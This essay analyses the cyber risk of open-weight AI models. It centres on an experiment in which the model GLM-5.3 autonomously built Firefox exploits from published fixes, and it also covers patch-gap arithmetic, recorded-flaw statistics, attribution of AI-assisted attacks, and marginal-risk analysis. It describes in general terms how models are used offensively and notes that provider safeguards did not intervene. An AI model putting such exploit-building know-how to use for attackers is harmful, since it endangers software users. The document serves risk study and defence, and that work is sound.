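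Defenders with access to the best closed models still have an advantage after an open model arrives. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's scale, 11 points above the open model GLM-5.3. So the bank can use a better model than the criminal if a developer gives it access. But it may need to keep moving to newer models, because an open model will probably be able to find the same things a few months later.

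### The patch-gap experiment

When an open-source project fixes a flaw, the fix can help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new public code and see roughly where the flaw was. An attacker can then work out how to exploit the flaw on machines that don't have the fix yet. Before AI, this took so much time and expertise that few attackers could do it within the patch gap.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues at Epoch AI (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this on its own. They chose Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes in the browser's code before the version containing them reaches users. The researchers recreated this situation realistically offline and gave the model only information that was public when each version came out.

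GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor would only have to load the page. An attacker who did this to a real person could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website.

The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. After setup, each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. Z.ai had published the weights in August, so the model could not have memorised these fixes during training.

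In one attempt, GLM-5.3 found an upcoming fix for a memory error and developed a way to read and change the browser's memory. Firefox's other protections still stopped it from reading the file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added stages until the attack worked. Against the most recent versions, the attack also needed a second, unpublished flaw. So the experiment tested more than the ability to read a fix, and releasing fixes faster would not have dealt with the second flaw.

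The $1,000 figure excludes the cost of building the offline environment and running earlier tests, which brought the researchers' total for Firefox to more than $100,000. A criminal starting from nothing might have to pay much of that, but only once, and could share the finished setup with others. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, all of which failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

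Some simple arithmetic shows why speed matters so much. Suppose a project takes $s$ days to release a fix after publishing it in the code, a user takes another $d$ days to install it, and an attacker needs $a$ days to turn the published fix into an attack. The number of days on which the attacker can use it against that user is

$$\max(0,\; s + d - a)$$

With invented numbers, the results look like this:

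| Situation | Days to release | Days to install | Days to build the attack | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker works by hand | 7 | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| Attacker uses a capable model | 7 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Same model, faster release | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Same model, fix kept private until release | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Before the attacker had the model, this user was safe from attacks built from the published fix without doing anything unusual. Once the attacker has the model, the user is exposed for more than a week, though the project can undo most of the damage by changing how it releases fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend both changes in the last two rows. They also advise projects not to fix several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but that may not be fast enough against an attack that takes under two days to build.

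Closing the source code would give only limited protection. Models are getting better at turning a compiled program back into readable code, and Anthropic has shown that its Mythos model can recover fixes from Windows this way. The researchers didn't test whether open-weight models can do the same.

In both the patch gap and a misuser's refusal to repair a model, an old copy remains in use after a better one exists. The difference is that Firefox users want the fix, and most will get it without having to think about it, so the attacker's advantage over each user eventually ends. A criminal can leave a copy of GLM-5.3 unrepaired forever, so $d$ has no end for that copy, and the criminal can keep using it to attack browsers even as they improve.

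The two cases look more alike when the target rarely updates. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that phone operating systems and router software have patch gaps too. Someone who never updates a router may be exposed for years. But that owner has only failed to install an existing fix, and the manufacturer or internet provider may be able to install it for them, which nobody can do for the criminal's model.

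The experiment also helped defenders. A criminal who found the unpublished flaw would have kept it secret, but Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. An open-weight model had helped people outside Mozilla find the flaw, and everyone who installed the update benefited.

Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will favor attackers or defenders overall, which seems right because they tested only the attack. A fairer test would give a second team the same model and the same $100,000 to protect Firefox, and see how many of the attacks still worked.

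### Flaws found, repaired and exploited

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has considered whether capable open models have led to more successful attacks outside the laboratory. He argued in October 2026 that little had changed in the month or so since GLM-5.3's weights came out. He thought the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would reflect existing trends speeding up rather than a new level of danger.

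Lambert was responding to much more pessimistic forecasts. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

A few weeks later, there was a rush of disclosures of critical flaws, including in GitLab, a service many programmers use to store and manage code. People called it Black October. There were also more reports of hacking. In response, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a costly, forced change in how companies maintain software. He also thought he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability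 rather than collapse.

His original argument is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because GLM-5.3 has skills close to those of Mythos Preview and no disaster followed in the first weeks. It is weaker evidence about slower harm, because attackers need time to build tools around a model and a victim may not discover a break-in for months. Lambert notes that in the Firefox attack, an attacker who has found an exploit must still get people to visit the page.

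Black October is also hard to interpret, because a disclosed flaw is often one that a defender found first. Lambert sees the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system is working. The hacks he mentions are more worrying, but the best-known one hit the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and he acknowledges that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

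Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported more than 100,000 recorded software flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent.

The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4 per cent while the number of recorded flaws doubled. On these figures, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with roughly 700 of those recorded in 2025. Defenders still found far more flaws than attackers are known to have used. The figures can't show how many of the other flaws attackers would have found if nobody had reported them, and attackers may yet exploit some of the most recent ones.

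Many attackers may not need new flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in September that criminals were clearly using AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out some parts of attacks. But he saw no rise in attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker. His best guess was that unpatched flaws several years old still gave attackers all the opportunities they needed.

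If Sanabria is right, ordinary criminals already have plenty of flaws to exploit, and a model would help them more by doing the rest of the work than by finding new ones. Saxe similarly thinks that no single task holds back the criminal economy. He expects the change to come from agents that help with many tasks in turn, so that one person can manage a team of them as they break into a network and spread through it.

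Finding flaws may not be the main obstacle for defenders either. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine reported on VulnCheck's critical review of the public ledger in which Anthropic lists flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the total had a recorded fix. Maintainers may have fixed some of the others without the ledger showing it, but the gap is large.

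A backlog like this makes an open release more dangerous. Attackers can't see the details of flaws that maintainers are still working on, but a similar model may help them find the same ones. The two reports of the same Apache flaw, eight days apart, suggest this can happen quickly. If capable models tend to find the same flaws, attackers have a fair chance of finding any that are still unrepaired when an open model catches up.

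Defenders would then gain more from faster repairs than from a longer list of flaws. A model can both find a flaw and write the repair, but somebody has to check that the repair doesn't break anything, and the owners have to install it. A criminal has less to check, because he loses little if his first try crashes the bank's server. This supports Papadatos's comparison between the ransomware gang and the hospital, at least until maintainers get much more help.

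### What is known about attacks with open weights

The August 2026 attack on Taiwan's government comes close to a confirmed case of misuse. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream found the attack used "open-source AI agents", but it didn't name the model. An agent is a program that sends instructions to a model and carries out its replies. An open-source agent can work with a closed model as easily as with an open one, so it's unclear whether the attackers had downloaded any weights.

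*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the American consulting firm Booz Allen, may refer to the same attack. It says that suspected Chinese actors "reportedly" used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country that month. The attackers' identity and methods are both uncertain in that account, and it doesn't name the model they used either.

Victims have trouble telling which model attacked them because they see only what it did. The records on a bank's server might show which commands an attacker ran and how quickly, but two models can run the same commands. Hugging Face guessed wrong about the source of its July break-in, and OpenAI, which had records of what its own models had done, identified it.

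If the attacker had run GLM-5.2 on a private machine, no company would have had such records. Investigators could still learn the answer if the police seized the machine, if a gang member talked, or if the attacker left instructions for the model on the victim's computer. Otherwise they would have to infer it from weak clues.

This makes the public record lopsided. Some of the best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking involve Claude. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used it for a large spying campaign in which AI did almost all the work, as Booz Allen recounts. Anthropic could describe the campaign in detail because the attackers had used its service. We can't tell from the number of published cases whether similar attacks with open weights are rarer, or equally common and harder to recognise.

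The evidence is much clearer for synthetic images of child sexual abuse, where modified open-weight models are the most common tools. For cyberattacks, there are too few confirmed cases to conclude either that open weights have done little harm or that attackers already rely on them.

### What the misuser would have without open weights

Even a confirmed attack with GLM-5.3 would not show that publishing its weights caused the harm, since the attacker might have managed without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed studying this through marginal risk, which is the risk open models add beyond that already posed by closed models or older technology.

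Their method has six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, works out how serious it already is without open models, and reviews existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open models add to the threat, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. The group found that much of the research on the dangers of open models left out some of these steps.

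The Firefox experiment fits the method well. The threat is an attacker who uses a published fix to attack users who haven't received it yet. Experts could already do this by hand, and people with special access to the best closed models could do it too. Automatic updates were the main defence, and they worked partly because so few people had the skill to act in time. GLM-5.3 makes the attack possible for people who have some money but lack that skill. Releasing fixes to users faster would remove much of the added risk. It remains uncertain how many criminals could build the setup that cost Epoch so much, and how many would bother while old flaws still work.

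Skilled attackers have other options. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. It also reported the security firm Aisle's claim that its own AI system had outperformed Mythos in several tests. Government hackers, who have expertise and money, would therefore have lost relatively little if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, though they might still value running a model without leaving records at an American company.

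A less skilled attacker might try to trick a closed model into helping. Attackers have already misused Claude, so this is possible, but a developer that notices can fix the weakness and close the attacker's account. Tests by FAR.AI and Fasano and colleagues suggest that some closed models are much harder to trick than others.

Control over access helps only when a provider uses it. Ament and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai, and described the work as a security exercise. Apart from that description, nothing they did would have distinguished them from real attackers, and none of the providers' safeguards intervened. If providers of closed models were equally lax, open weights would add much less risk, because a misuser could get nearly the same help from an ordinary account. A provider could still tighten its rules later or give its records to the police.

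Marginal risk is highest for the first open model to reach a new level of skill, because the older open models a misuser could use instead are weaker. Before August 2026, the alternative was GLM-5.2 or something similar, which AISI had found to be well short of Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 gave attackers without their own experts something they could not easily get elsewhere. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, attackers already had GLM-5.3, so the extra risk was only the difference between the two.

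Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thinks defenders should plan for attackers to have these models. His *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) discusses a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He agrees with what he takes to be the agencies' view, that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking tools to people with good intentions, so organisations need to be ready.

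The advice is sensible for the bank, which can't stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing a model but can install its updates sooner. Developers can still help by waiting, because maintainers have thousands of reported flaws to repair and would get through more of them with a few extra months before the next jump in open models. The extra time would help much less for the owner of an old router who never installs updates.
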